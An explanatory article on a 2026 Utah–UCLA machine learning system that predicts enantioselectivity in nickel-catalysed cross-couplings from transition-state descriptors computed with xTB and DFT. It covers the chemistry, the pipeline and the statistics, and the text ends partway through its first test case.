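# Predicting which mirror-image form a drug-making reaction will produce: the 2026 Utah–UCLA machine learning system

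## Mirror-image molecules and why their formation is hard to predict

Many medicines are molecules that exist in two mirror-image forms, and the chemists who make them usually want only one. *Transferable enantioselectivity models from sparse data* (Gallarati, Bucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine learning system that predicts how much of each form a reaction will produce and can learn from the few dozen results a chemist might have early in a project. Simone Gallarati and Erin Bucci wrote the paper with Abigail Doyle of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Matthew Sigman of the University of Utah, so it is called the Utah–UCLA study for short. *Nature* published it online on 11 February 2026 and in print on 19 March. All its reactions belong to one family, in which a nickel catalyst joins two carbon-based fragments and creates a left- or right-handed carbon atom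 where they meet. The University of Utah presented the system as a way to speed up drug discovery in a press release of 11 March, *AI tool streamlines drug synthesis* (2026).

### What the two forms do in the body

Chemists call the two mirror-image forms of a molecule enantiomers. Both contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but like a left and a right glove, they cannot be rotated to match. The usual cause is a carbon atom attached to four different groups, which can be arranged around it in two mirror-image ways.

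Enantiomers have essentially the same physical and chemical properties except in one-handed surroundings, according to the FDA's *Development of New Stereoisomeric Drugs* (1992), the US drug regulator's policy on such molecules. The body provides such surroundings because its proteins consist of amino acids of a single hand, so the two forms of a drug can fit the same protein quite differently.

Levodopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, is a good example because doctors have tried it both with and without its mirror image. Patients need more dopamine in the brain, but dopamine cannot get there from the blood. Levodopa can, and the body then converts it to dopamine. McVicker and O'Boyle (2024) recount in *Chirality of New Drug Approvals (2013–2022)* that researchers first tested the drug in 1967 as a racemate, a 50:50 mixture of the two enantiomers. It relieved symptoms very well but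 had unacceptable side effects, including granulocytopenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells. The body cannot convert the right-handed form (D-dopa) to dopamine, and the FDA links this form to the granulocytopenia. When later investigators gave the left-handed form (L-dopa) alone, the treatment worked better and was less toxic.

Thalidomide is a more famous example but a weaker one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2001), which announced that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, cited the thalidomide disaster as a case where the difference between the two forms was a matter of life and death. Only one form causes birth defects, but McVicker and O'Boyle point out that the two forms turn into each other rapidly inside the body, so a pure dose of the "safe" one could still have done harm.

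Handedness matters more for some drugs than for others. Both enantiomers of warfarin prevent clotting, and about 60% of the less active form of ibuprofen turns into the active form after the patient swallows it. The FDA therefore allows companies to develop racemates, though it expects them to know what each enantiomer in the mixture does. Companies have mostly moved to single enantiomers. McVicker and O'Boyle counted 278 small-molecule drugs that the FDA approved from 2013 to 2022. Of these, 59% were single enantiomers, 38% had no handedness, and only ten, or 3.6%, were racemates, down from 11% in the previous decade.

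### How a one-handed catalyst favours one product

A reaction that creates a new handed carbon atom from ingredients with no handedness gives a 50:50 mixture of left- and right-handed products. The route to each product passes through a transition state, the highest-energy arrangement of atoms on the path of a reaction step. The barrier is the difference in energy between the starting materials and the transition state. The transition states for the two products are exact mirror images, so they have equal energies. The two barriers are therefore equal, and the two products form equally fast.

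A one-handed catalyst makes a reaction favor one mirror-image product over the other. A right hand fits a right-handed glove better than a left hand does, because the two combinations of hand and glove are not reflections of each other. Similarly, the two transition states that include the catalyst differ in shape and therefore in energy, and the product with the lower barrier forms faster. Chemists can also get one hand by starting from a one-handed natural substance or by temporarily attaching a one-handed group to the starting material. A catalyst has the advantage that less of it is needed. Li and Reid (2025) note in *Connecting the complexity of stereoselective synthesis to the evolution of predictive tools* that a reaction usually needs a catalyst in an amount of 20% or less, whereas a one-handed reagent must be added in the full amount.

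William Knowles showed that metal-based catalysts could do this for hydrogenation, the addition of hydrogen to a molecule, and his work quickly led to an industrial process for L-dopa. He shared the 2001 Nobel Prize for it. Work in the field received another Nobel Prize in 2026, when the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (2026) named Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai for discovering non-linear effects and autocatalysis in asymmetric synthesis, the making of molecules in a chosen mirror-image form.

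In broad terms, the metal in a metal-catalysed coupling holds two fragments and forms the bond between them. The ligand, a molecule bound to the metal, supplies the handedness by surrounding the metal with a lopsided pocket. Most atoms in the two fragments, called coupling partners or substrates, end up in the product. The fragments also take up space and carry charge in the pocket, so they affect how well the ligand controls the product's handedness.

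Chemists represent this with a simple drawing of the metal viewed head-on. They divide the space around it into four quadrants and shade the ones that the ligand's bulky groups block. Li and Reid illustrate this with a ruthenium hydrogenation catalyst whose ligand blocks the top left and bottom right. The starting material can approach the metal in two ways, each leading to a different product. One approach pushes the starting material's large groups into the blocked quadrants, so the reaction favors the product of the other.

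The drawing works well for explaining known results but is much less useful for predicting whether a ligand will give a 75:25 mixture or a 95:5 one. Li and Reid attribute the difficulty to the forces involved, which are mostly weak attractions and repulsions between groups that aren't bonded to each other. Every component of the reaction, including the solvent, affects these forces, and a small change to any component can shift the outcome a lot, often unpredictably.

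### Nickel couplings and their five ligand classes

The reactions in the Utah–UCLA study are nickel cross-couplings, in which nickel joins two different molecules through a new carbon–carbon bond. In most of them, one molecule contributes a flat carbon atom, written C(sp²), of the kind found in benzene rings and double bonds. The other contributes a carbon atom, written C(sp³), whose four bonds point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Only the C(sp³) carbon can be a handed centre. Drug researchers need molecules rich in C(sp³) carbons, and nickel is good at coupling them because it reacts readily with carbon radicals, fragments in which a carbon atom has an unpaired electron. *Recent Advancements in Nickel-Catalyzed Electrochemical Reductive Cross-Coupling* notes that nickel is also cheaper and more abundant than palladium, the traditional metal for couplings.

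Radicals also let a chemist start from a cheap 50:50 mixture of mirror-image forms. When the C(sp³) partner becomes a radical, its carbon generally loses any handedness it had, so the catalyst can convert both forms into the same product.

Two steps at the nickel atom could decide which mirror-image form that product takes. *Nickel-Mediated Radical Capture* (Spielvogel, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual proposal. In the first step, radical capture, nickel in its +2 state, already carrying the flat-carbon partner, takes up the radical and becomes nickel in the +3 state. In the second, reductive elimination, the two fragments bond to each other and leave the metal as the finished product.

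Either radical capture or reductive elimination can set the handedness, depending on whether capture is reversible. If capture is irreversible, the outcome is fixed by which face of the radical nickel binds, and so depends on the barriers to capture. If nickel can release and recapture the radical many times before the final bond forms, the face it first bound no longer matters, and the outcome depends on the barriers to reductive elimination. The ligand may behave quite differently in the two steps because the atoms around the nickel have moved.

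The same step may not set the handedness in every reaction of this family, and even the order of events before the candidate steps is unsettled. *Metal-Catalyzed Enantioconvergent Transformations* describes two proposals for couplings of this type. In one, a radical reacts with nickel(II), as above. In the other, a reducing agent first brings the nickel down to the +1 state, and the nickel then reacts with the C(sp³) partner. Both lead to nickel(III) and then to reductive elimination. Gallarati and colleagues think the mechanism probably shifts subtly as ligands and partners change, and that the handedness-setting step may shift with it.

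All the ligands in the study bind nickel through two nitrogen atoms, one in each of two rings. The five classes of ligand differ in their rings and in how those rings connect.

| Class | Rings that hold the nickel | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| BiOx | two oxazolines | direct |
| BOX | two oxazolines | through one carbon atom |
| BiIm | two imidazolines | direct |
| PyOx | a pyridine and an oxazoline | direct |
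| PyIm | a pyridine and an imidazoline | direct |

An oxazoline is a five-membered ring with one nitrogen and one oxygen. An imidazoline has a second nitrogen in place of the oxygen, and chemists can adjust the ligand further by attaching a group to that nitrogen. Pyridine is a flat six-membered ring with one nitrogen and no handedness, so in PyOx and PyIm ligands the handedness has to come from the other ring.

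These seemingly small differences can determine whether a reaction works. *Nickel-Catalyzed Radical Mechanisms* describes a reaction that adds two flat rings across a double bond. A BiOx ligand gave high yield and high selectivity, while the similar BOX ligand gave no product. Even a ligand from a successful class can give poor results. According to *Further Developments and Applications of Oxazoline-Containing Ligands in Asymmetric Catalysis*, an early coupling with a BiOx ligand, from Gary Molander's group, gave its product in 52% yield with only a 75:25 preference for one mirror-image form. Doyle and Sigman later used a BiOx ligand with different coupling partners and got yields up to 88% with high selectivity. Chemists often have to restart the search for a ligand when the partners change.

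### From an energy gap to a mixture of products

Chemists report the balance of the two forms as enantiomeric excess (e.e.), the percentage of one form minus the percentage of the other. A 50:50 mixture has 0% e.e., a 95:5 mixture has 90%, and a pure form has 100%.

The models in the Utah–UCLA study predict something else, the difference in height between the two barriers. Its symbol is ΔΔG‡ and its unit is kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). Schmid, Schlosser and colleagues (2024), in *Catalysing (organo-)catalysis*, spell out the standard picture behind it. Catalyst and starting material combine in two ways, one leading to each product, and the two combinations swap back and forth much faster than either reacts further. The barriers alone then decide the result. Since the rate of a step falls exponentially with the height of its barrier, dividing one rate by the other leaves only the gap:

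ΔΔG‡ = RT ln(major product / minor product)

R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. At 25 °C, RT is 0.593 kcal/mol.

A product with 74% e.e. is 87% one form and 13% the other, since the two percentages add up to 100 and differ by 74. The ratio is 6.69, its natural logarithm is 1.90, and multiplying by 0.593 gives an energy gap of 1.13 kcal/mol. For 90% e.e., the ratio is 95/5 = 19, the logarithm is 2.94, and the gap is about 1.74 kcal/mol. Both gaps are smaller than the energy of a hydrogen bond between two water molecules, and improving a mediocre 74% e.e. to a good 90% means widening the gap by only 0.6 kcal/mol.

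It follows that small errors in a predicted gap matter. In one of the Utah–UCLA study's tests, on ligand and partner combinations absent from the training data, the mean absolute error (the average size of the miss) was 0.29 kcal/mol. If a model predicts 1.13 and the truth lies 0.29 to either side, the real e.e. is anywhere from about 61% to 83%. In other words, the unwanted form might be a fifth of the product or less than a tenth of it. The same error does less damage further up the scale, as the formula shows at 25 °C:

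| Predicted e.e. | Ratio of products | Energy gap (kcal/mol) | e.e. if the gap is off by 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 : 25 | 0.65 | 30% to 66% |
| 74% | 87 : 13 | 1.13 | 61% to 83% |
| 90% | 95 : 5 | 1.74 | 84% to 94% |
| 95% | 97.5 : 2.5 | 2.17 | 92% to 97% |

Because 0.29 is an average, some predictions miss by more than these ranges allow.

The uneven relationship between the energy gap and e.e. also affects how to judge a prediction method. *Molecular Understanding and Practical In Silico Catalyst Design in Computational Organocatalysis* calculates that at −20 °C, increasing the gap from 0 to 0.5 kcal/mol raises the e.e. from 0 to 46%, while increasing it from 2.0 to 2.5 adds only 2.3 percentage points. A method tested only on highly selective reactions can therefore make large errors in energy and still appear accurate in e.e. Researchers also need to test it on moderately selective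 reactions to learn whether it can tell good ligands from bad ones.

### Two older routes to a prediction

The direct approach is to compute both energy barriers and subtract one from the other. A chemist proposes a mechanism, models each competing transition state, and calculates the energies with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-chemical method that is fairly accurate but slow. This approach needs no experimental data, and it helps explain why the reaction favors one mirror-image form. Several groups have automated parts of the process with programs such as AARON and CatVS.

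The prediction depends on a small difference between two much larger numbers, the energies of the competing transition states. Some of the error cancels because the two transition states resemble each other, but the remaining error can still ruin the prediction. An accuracy of 1 kcal/mol is a respectable goal for a computed energy. If the true gap is 1.13 kcal/mol and the calculation is off by 1, the predicted e.e. is either 11% or 95%, depending on the direction of the error. A chemist would reject a ligand predicted to give 11% but consider it very promising at 95%.

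Flexible catalysts make prediction harder. Both a ligand with rotating side groups and the reaction partners can adopt many shapes, so each "transition state" is a set of structures with slightly different energies. Every low-energy structure contributes to the rate, and missing an important one changes the predicted result. *An induced-fit model for asymmetric organocatalytic reactions* reports that predictions for large, flexible catalysts require a huge number of extremely accurate relative rates, and that no computational approach has yet become the method of choice.

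Chemists also need to know which step to compute. Harabuchi, Staub and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Enantioselectivity via Kinetic Simulations on Gigantic Reaction Path Networks*, observe that most calculations fix the deciding step in advance and assume that the various shapes of its transition state contribute according to their energies. They dropped both assumptions and mapped a whole network of reaction paths, using a neural network to help supply the energies. Their approach is impressive but computationally demanding. Having to choose the deciding step beforehand is a real handicap for nickel couplings, where it may change from ligand to ligand. Gallarati and colleagues count only a few successes in using DFT to screen catalysts.

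The other approach starts from experiments and skips the barriers. A chemist describes each molecule by a set of descriptors, numbers such as the width of a group or the charge on an atom, and fits an equation that links them to measured selectivities. The idea goes back to Louis Hammett, who in 1937 put numbers on the electronic effect of groups attached to a benzene ring. Schmid and colleagues give the usual modern form:

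ΔΔG‡ = m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + … + mₙxₙ + k

The x's are descriptors, and fitting the equation to the data gives the weights m and the constant k. Once fitted, the equation can score a new ligand almost instantly. It works even when nobody knows the mechanism. The weights give some indication of which features matter, though a feature may correlate with the outcome without causing it.

In *Holistic prediction of enantioselectivity in asymmetric catalysis*, Reid and Sigman (2019) pooled published results for one class of metal-free catalysts, chiral phosphoric acids, in reactions that add various partners to imines (molecules with a carbon–nitrogen double bond). The equations they fitted carried over to reactions outside the pool. *Theoretical Perspectives in Organocatalysis* gives the size of the dataset as 367 reactions and the accuracy on similar processes as within 5% e.e. The same review covers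 work that Gallarati and co-workers did in Lausanne in 2021, before Gallarati moved to the United States. They took their descriptors from the structures just before and just after the deciding transition state, a choice that anticipated the 2026 system. Their model reached an R² of 0.97 (1 would be a perfect fit) on catalysts not used in training, but it was predicting e.e. values computed with DFT. These values are free of the noise and surprises of laboratory results, so the figure does not carry over to real reactions.

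Regression of this kind usually needs a lot of data, and a chemist with a new nickel coupling might have only thirty results. In *Data-Driven Prediction of Enantioselectivity for the Sharpless Asymmetric Dihydroxylation*, Ocampo, Altundas and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,007 results for a single, very well-studied reaction to get mean absolute errors of 0.3 kcal/mol or less.

The deeper problem, to my reader's eye at least as serious as the first, lies in the equation itself.

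When an equation has separate terms for ligand and partner descriptors, their contributions add up. If ligand 2 is rated 0.4 kcal/mol above ligand 1 with one partner, it must be rated exactly 0.4 above ligand 1 with every other partner, so the same ligand comes out best for all of them. In real nickel couplings, the best ligand varies with the partners, which is why chemists keep changing ligand class when they change partners. Adding terms that multiply ligand and partner descriptors can loosen the constraint, but each term adds another weight to fit and so requires still more data.

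A change in which step sets the product's handedness causes a similar problem. Weights fitted to reactions where radical capture sets the handedness may not hold for reactions where reductive elimination does, and descriptors of the ligand alone don't show that the step has changed.

An obvious remedy is to take the descriptors from the transition states, where the ligand and the reaction partners are already in close contact. *Benchmarking molecular representations and machine learning algorithms for asymmetric catalysis* notes that descriptors based on the mechanism usually require high-level computations. Using DFT for hundreds of flexible nickel complexes would take too much computing time. Gallarati and colleagues still used transition states, but for most of the work they replaced DFT with a rougher and much faster method of finding the structures.

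## How the system turns a reaction into numbers

The faster method is extended tight binding, or xTB. Like DFT, it treats the electrons quantum-mechanically, but it replaces the slowest parts with simple formulas whose constants its developers fitted in advance. Gallarati and colleagues report that switching to xTB cut the time needed to optimise their structures from months to days. That let them model the nickel complex for many combinations of ligand and partners, measure each model in hundreds of ways, and use regression to relate the measurements to selectivities found in the laboratory.

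The ligand L66 illustrates the steps. It belongs to the BiIm class, and each half carries a branched four-carbon chain and a benzene ring with two bulky tert-butyl groups. The researchers wanted to predict how L66 would perform in a reaction that couples a styrene oxide with a flat ring carrying an iodine atom. The styrene oxide's small oxygen-containing ring opens to give the radical.

### Building the structures

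The pipeline starts from templates, which are nickel structures the researchers had already computed. Separate templates cover the routes to the two mirror-image products. A program called AaronTools fits L66 onto each template. This gives only one of the many shapes the complex can adopt, so another program, Molassembler, converts the structure into a graph (a record of the atoms and the bonds between them) and generates about 250 shapes from it. Molassembler holds the atoms directly around the nickel in place and varies the rest. It is fast because it doesn't simulate the molecule's motion. For 29 ligands, it produced about 10,000 rough transition states in just over three minutes.

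These structures are only guesses. xTB first refines each one while holding key bonds and angles fixed, such as the bonds between the nickel and the two carbons it will join. The system then releases those bonds and angles and searches for the exact structure. If the energy of the complex is pictured as a landscape in which each position is a different arrangement of the atoms, an intermediate sits at the bottom of a valley and a transition state sits at a mountain pass between two valleys. Gaussian 16, a widely used quantum-chemistry program, has a routine for finding both, and a short script lets that routine use energies and forces from xTB.

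Other groups have saved time by freezing the forming and breaking bonds at plausible lengths. Gallarati and colleagues object that this limits the use of physically meaningful descriptors. The chemist sets the length of a frozen bond, so that length can't help distinguish L66 from another ligand.

The pipeline then checks each structure's vibrations. An intermediate sits at the bottom of an energy valley, where any small push meets an opposing force and every vibration has an ordinary frequency. A transition state sits at a pass between valleys, where the energy falls along one direction, and the calculation gives an imaginary frequency for motion that way. The pipeline therefore keeps intermediates with no imaginary frequency and transition states with exactly one. It also checks the size of the imaginary frequency, since a very small value often comes from a rotating side group rather than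 a forming bond.

Many of the surviving shapes are nearly identical, so a clustering program picks out a smaller set that covers all the distinct shapes within 10 kcal/mol of the lowest-energy one. The pipeline then recomputes the energy of each with ωB97X-3c, a relatively fast form of DFT, and includes the average effect of the solvent. This takes only one DFT energy calculation per shape, whereas optimising a structure with DFT would mean repeating the calculation after every small movement of the atoms.

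The largest job in the study covered 195 ligands, required about 70,000 optimised geometries and took about two weeks. For comparison, Haas, Kalyani and Sigman (2025), in *Applying statistical modeling strategies to sparse datasets in synthetic chemistry*, mention an earlier neural network trained to predict the selectivity of another coupling from 17 transition states that took a lot of computation.

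### Three structures for each reaction

L66 goes through this process for three structures: the transition state for radical capture, the nickel(III) intermediate that capture produces, and the transition state for reductive elimination. The pipeline joins their descriptors into one long row of numbers that represents the reaction.

Because the system describes all three, researchers don't have to decide beforehand which step sets the handedness. This mattered in the styrene oxide work, where equations based only on the reductive elimination transition state predicted new combinations of ligand and partners inaccurately. The researchers think this may be because the step that sets the handedness shifts.

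The equation can't switch from one step to the other, because its weights are the same for every reaction. What it can do is include terms from both:

ΔΔG‡ = m₁x₁(capture) + m₂x₂(intermediate) + m₃x₃(elimination) + … + k

This should work well when the descriptors of the unimportant step vary little or correlate with those of the important step. Otherwise, the fitted weights are a compromise between two kinds of reaction.

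The same structures also help with the older equations' other weakness, which is that they rank ligands in the same order for every partner. Each structure contains both L66 and its partners, so a descriptor such as the crowding around a carbon atom depends on both. Suppose two ligands give crowding values of 60 and 65 with one partner, but 66 and 62 with another. If each extra point of crowding adds 0.1 kcal/mol to the energy gap, the second ligand is better by 0.5 kcal/mol with the first partner and worse by 0.4 kcal/mol with the other. The equation can still be a plain sum with one weight per descriptor because the descriptor values already reflect the interaction between ligand and partner.

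Earlier work provides some precedent for this. Haas and colleagues describe a metal-free reaction that chemists modelled in 2015 and again in 2017, the second time using descriptors from stand-ins for the transition state. The new descriptors better captured the weak attractions between catalyst and starting material and produced a simpler equation. *Mechanism-based features* reports a related benefit in predicting whether reactions would work at all. With little data, descriptors based on the mechanism improved balanced accuracy by up to 14% and the F1-score, another measure of correct classification, by up to 25%. However, that study predicted yield, which depends on many things that don't affect handedness.

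All three structures are based on a proposed mechanism in which nickel(II) captures a radical. If some couplings go through nickel(I) instead, the capture transition state describes a step that doesn't happen in those reactions. Its descriptors might still correlate with the selectivity, since they reflect the size and charge of the same ligand and partners.

### From shapes to descriptors

The pipeline measures the part of the structure that all the reactions in a dataset share, such as the nickel atom, the two nitrogens that hold it, and the carbons that will form the new bond. "The charge on the first nitrogen" therefore means the same thing for L66 as for any other ligand.

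Some descriptors are geometric. The buried volume of an atom is the percentage of an imaginary sphere around it that other atoms fill. A sphere with a radius of 2 ångströms (about the length of a bond to nickel) covers only the immediate surroundings, while one with a radius of 4 ångströms also includes bulky groups further out. A Sterimol width measures how far a group sticks out sideways from a chosen bond. The smallest width is called B1 and the largest B5, so a flat group has a small B1 and a large B5. Other geometric descriptors are bond lengths and angles.

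The electronic descriptors include the charge on each atom, the distribution of the unpaired electron, and the energies of the orbitals where the complex most easily loses or gains an electron.

Gallarati and colleagues report 189 geometric and steric properties and 75 electronic ones, each summarised in four ways, for a total of 756 values per structure. This total fits if the 189 already include the 75 electronic properties, leaving 114 geometric and steric ones; separate counts would give 1,056 values. The split into 114 and 75 also gives the 1,251 descriptors reported for the styrene oxide model, where the researchers used three summaries for each steric property and one for each electronic property: 3 × (3 × 114 + 75) = 1,251.

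The summaries are necessary because each structure has many shapes. The pipeline considers those within 5 kcal/mol of the most stable one and records the smallest value, the largest value, the value for the most stable shape, and a weighted average called the Boltzmann average. In the average, each shape counts in proportion to exp(−G/RT), where G is its free energy above the most stable shape. The following invented example has three shapes at 25 °C:

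| Shape | Free energy (kcal/mol) | Weight in the average | Buried volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 83.9% | 60% |
| B | 1 | 15.5% | 50% |
| C | 3 | 0.5% | 70% |

The smallest buried volume is 50%, the largest is 70%, the most stable shape has 60%, and the average is 58.5%. Shape C hardly affects the average, but it sets the maximum. The minimum and maximum show the range of shapes a ligand can adopt, including rare ones. That can be useful for a flexible ligand like L66, but it can also give a lot of influence to a shape that barely contributes to the reaction.

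### Choosing four descriptors from more than a thousand

The styrene oxide model was built from 52 reactions: 29 ligands tested with one pair of partners, and one ligand tested with 23 other pairs. The 1,251 available descriptors can form about 100 billion sets of four, and some of those sets will fit 52 results well by luck. Haas and colleagues warn that offering an algorithm too many descriptors can produce such spurious correlations. They also recommend, from experience, about 8 to 10 data points for every parameter in a model. The study's four-descriptor equations roughly follow this rule, with 13 reactions per descriptor in the styrene oxide set and about 10 and 12 in the two sets that the researchers built from several published reactions. But the rule applies only to the size of the final equation, so following it does not prevent a lucky choice of descriptors.

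An algorithm called Boruta does the first round of selection. It copies every descriptor and shuffles the copy's values among the reactions to remove any link with the selectivity. It then trains a large set of decision trees on the real and scrambled descriptors together. Boruta keeps a real descriptor only if it is repeatedly more useful than the best scrambled one.

The researchers next used cross-validation to look for the best sets of four among the remaining descriptors. Ordinary cross-validation divides the reactions into several groups, fits an equation to all but one, tests it on the group left out, and repeats this until each group has been left out once. If the same tests are used both to choose the descriptors and to measure the error, the reported error will be too low, because the chosen set did well partly by luck. Nested cross-validation avoids this by using only the training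 groups to choose the descriptors and keeping the group left out for the test. The researchers repeated the procedure with different divisions and stratified the groups so that each had a similar mix of reactions.

The paper describes the Boruta step as coming before the cross-validation. If Boruta used all the reactions, those in the test groups had already influenced which descriptors were available, and the cross-validated errors are probably somewhat too low. Predictions for reactions that the researchers ran afterwards are better evidence because they don't have this problem.

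To compare the finished equations, the researchers used 5 × 2 cross-validation. They split the data in half, trained on one half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves. They did this five times. The ten test errors measure how well an equation predicts and how much its performance depends on the split. The test is demanding for a small dataset because half of the 52 reactions leaves only 26 for fitting four weights and a constant.

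The five best equations for the styrene oxide reaction had root-mean-square errors between 0.29 and 0.32 kcal/mol. This measure penalises large misses more heavily than the mean absolute error does. Because the five errors were so similar, the system averages the equations' predictions, weighting each according to its test error, and uses the standard deviation of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. For L66, in a coupling that had given a mediocre result with another ligand, the predicted gap was 1.50 ± 0.18 kcal/mol, which corresponds to 85% e.e. at 25 °C, with a range of about 81% to 89%.

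That range can understate the real error. It measures how much the equations disagree, but they were all fitted to the same reactions and can all be wrong in the same direction. Writing about another kind of model in *The Future of Foundation Machine Learning Potentials and DFT in Homogeneous Catalysis*, Ferrer, Munarriz and colleagues (2026) argue that an uncertainty estimate is useful only if it matches the real errors on average, and that it rarely does without calibration on relevant examples.

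The researchers mostly used linear equations because these are easy to interpret and work better with small datasets. Haas and colleagues note that most nonlinear methods need more data and overfit more easily, meaning they fit the noise in the measurements. This noise matters because, by their calculation, rounding a product ratio of 98.5:1.5 to 99:1 changes the energy gap by about 0.25 kcal/mol, nearly as much as the test errors of the five equations.

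### Whether xTB is accurate enough

The energy gaps that the system predicts are mostly below 2 kcal/mol, and xTB's energies can be wrong by much more than that. The system uses a version called GFN2-xTB. The paper that introduced it, *GFN2-xTB*, lists barrier heights among its "off-target" properties, though it reports smaller errors for them than comparable methods. *Learning Potential Energy Surfaces of Hydrogen Atom Transfer Reactions in Peptides* (2025) found that xTB consistently underestimated the barriers for hydrogen atoms moving within peptides. In one example, the two barriers were 2.50 and 2.85 electronvolts with xTB but 3.25 and 3.37 with DFT. These errors are about 17 and 12 kcal/mol, so the difference between the two barriers would still be wrong by about 5 kcal/mol.

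xTB is less accurate for compounds of transition metals than for ordinary organic molecules, according to *Extensions to Extended Tight-Binding Methods for Transition-Metal Containing Systems* (2026). In its tests on iron complexes, adjusting xTB's spin parameters could not reliably make it predict the right arrangement of unpaired electrons. The nickel pipeline uses a variant of xTB designed for unpaired electrons, which helps, but nickel(III) is still difficult to model.

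*Beyond the Training Domain* (2026) found better agreement, with xTB and DFT energy differences deviating by less than 25% on average, including for rhodium and platinum catalysts. However, these were differences between a reference transition state and a machine-generated version of the same one. The agreement suggests that xTB roughly reproduces the energy surface near a transition state, but it is little evidence of how well xTB predicts the energy difference between the routes to two mirror-image products.

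The system takes the energy gap from experiments rather than subtracting one xTB barrier from another, so these problems are not fatal. It uses xTB to find the shapes, to correct their energies for heat and vibration, and to calculate the descriptors. *Overview on Building Blocks and Applications of Efficient and Robust Extended Tight Binding* (2025) describes the first two as standard uses. The regression then learns how the descriptors relate to the experimental energy gap.

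This makes consistent errors harmless, such as xTB making every nickel–nitrogen bond too long by the same small amount. Suppose xTB always gives a value x′ = a + bx where the true value is x. Then a term mx in the ideal equation equals (m/b)x′ − ma/b, so the fitted weight and constant change but the predictions stay the same.

But no choice of weights can remove errors that vary irregularly from ligand to ligand. Errors in the energies of the shapes can also distort the descriptors somewhat, even though DFT supplies most of that energy. In the invented example above, lowering shape B's energy by 1 kcal/mol would reduce the average buried volume from 58.5% to 55% but leave the minimum and maximum unchanged. And if an xTB search misses a real transition state, the descriptors are calculated without its shape.

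The researchers tested equations that use xTB descriptors of the transition states against equations that use DFT descriptors of simpler structures, and the xTB equations compared well.

### What newer methods could change

xTB has already improved since the version in the pipeline. *g-xTB* (2025) presents a successor that often halved the average errors of GFN2-xTB across about 32,000 relative energies, with substantial improvements for transition-metal complexes. It adds little to the computing time, and its developers propose it as a general replacement. It looks like the simplest upgrade for a pipeline of this kind.

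Machine-learned interatomic potentials would be a bigger change. These models learn from many quantum-chemical calculations to predict a structure's energy and the forces on its atoms directly from the atoms' positions. Chemists used to train one for each system they studied. Ferrer and colleagues review newer models meant to work on many kinds of molecules without retraining, thanks to datasets such as Open Molecules 2025, which contains more than 100 million DFT calculations.

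Ferrer and colleagues think that such potentials could take over the sampling of shapes and the search for likely transition states, which is most of what xTB does for L66. The potentials can also quickly calculate how the energy curves around a structure, which helps locate transition states. The researchers expect fast quantum methods to be used less for this exploratory work. They would still use DFT or a more accurate method wherever the answer depends on a difference of a few kcal/mol, partly because it is hard to tell from a potential's output when the electrons are behaving unusually.

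The Utah–UCLA pipeline already divides the work in a similar way, using xTB for exploration and DFT for energies. Its final predictions come from experimental data, so a potential's weakness with small energy gaps would matter less here than in a direct calculation of selectivity.

Nickel radicals remain a problem. Several arrangements of the electrons can have similar energies in the same structure, and a potential that uses only the positions of the atoms, the total charge and the total spin may not distinguish them. The DFT calculations used for training can also be unreliable for these radicals. Ferrer and colleagues cite a test on 17 metal complexes in which common forms of DFT had average errors of about 5 to 7 kcal/mol in the energy differences between spin states. Most potentials also don't provide the charges, spin densities and orbital energies used as descriptors, so the pipeline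 would probably still need xTB or DFT to calculate them after a potential had found the shapes.

Progress has been quick since that review appeared in April, at least outside nickel chemistry. Gao, Shayesteh Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-accurate atomistic modeling of enzyme catalysis using a machine learned potential*, simulated entire enzymes in solvent, with up to 54,000 atoms, and reproduced the experimental trend in barriers for one of them. Solvent had been one of Ferrer and colleagues' main concerns. For metal catalysts, Marks, Vandezande and Gomes (2026), in *Reliable and Efficient Automated Transition-State Searches with Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, compared GFN2-xTB and five machine-learned potentials on 58 reactions. One of the potentials, UMA-Medium, showed promise for transition-metal reactions, including a type absent from its training data. It is therefore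 a natural candidate to try in the nickel pipeline, keeping the experimental results and statistics the same, to test whether more accurate shapes improve the predictions.

### Code and data

Gallarati and colleagues have put their scripts, two notebooks and the descriptor spreadsheets on GitHub and Zenodo. The GitHub repository also has the template structures, the measured and predicted selectivities, and a set of published nickel couplings that other chemists can use to start a model for a new reaction. Running the whole pipeline requires Gaussian 16, a commercial program. A chemist working within this family of nickel couplings could start with the existing templates, but one working with another metal or mechanism would have to compute new ones first.

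## First test: cheap descriptors against expensive ones

Gallarati and colleagues first tested their descriptors on a reaction that Doyle's laboratory had already published. They wanted to know whether rough xTB measurements of the structures that form during the reaction could do as well as accurate DFT measurements of simpler stand-ins.

### The 2021 data

The data come from the styrene oxide coupling described above, reported in *Ni/Photoredox-Catalyzed Enantioselective Cross-Electrophile Coupling of Styrene Oxides with Aryl Iodides* (Lau, Borden and colleagues, 2021). The new handed carbon carries two flat rings, a pattern that also occurs in drugs such as tolterodine and sertraline. Each pure mirror-image form of a styrene oxide gave the same product with 91% e.e., as expected for a coupling that goes through a radical.

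In early trials, BiOx ligands gave good selectivity but low to moderate yields. A BiIm ligand, L6, did better, with a 66% yield and 89% e.e. To find out what made a ligand selective, Lau and colleagues ran the same coupling with 20 BiOx and 9 BiIm ligands. Only the ligand changed, so the data set has 29 selectivities for one product.

They used DFT to describe each ligand in three forms. The simplest was the free ligand. The next was the ligand on a nickel atom with two fluorine atoms (the NiF₂ complex), which takes little computation and holds the ligand in roughly the shape it has when bound to a metal. The most realistic was the ligand on a nickel atom that also carried a chlorine atom and the flat ring from the aryl iodide. This nickel–aryl complex resembles one that probably forms during the reaction.

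For each form, they fitted an equation with three descriptors and reported its adjusted R². Plain R² is the share of the variation in the data that an equation accounts for, and it never falls when the equation gains a term. The adjusted version includes a penalty for the number of terms:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

With n = 29 ligands and p = 3 descriptors, the penalty increases the unexplained share by 12%. The nickel–aryl complex gave the best fit, but Lau and colleagues thought the free ligand described the trend well enough and saved computing time.

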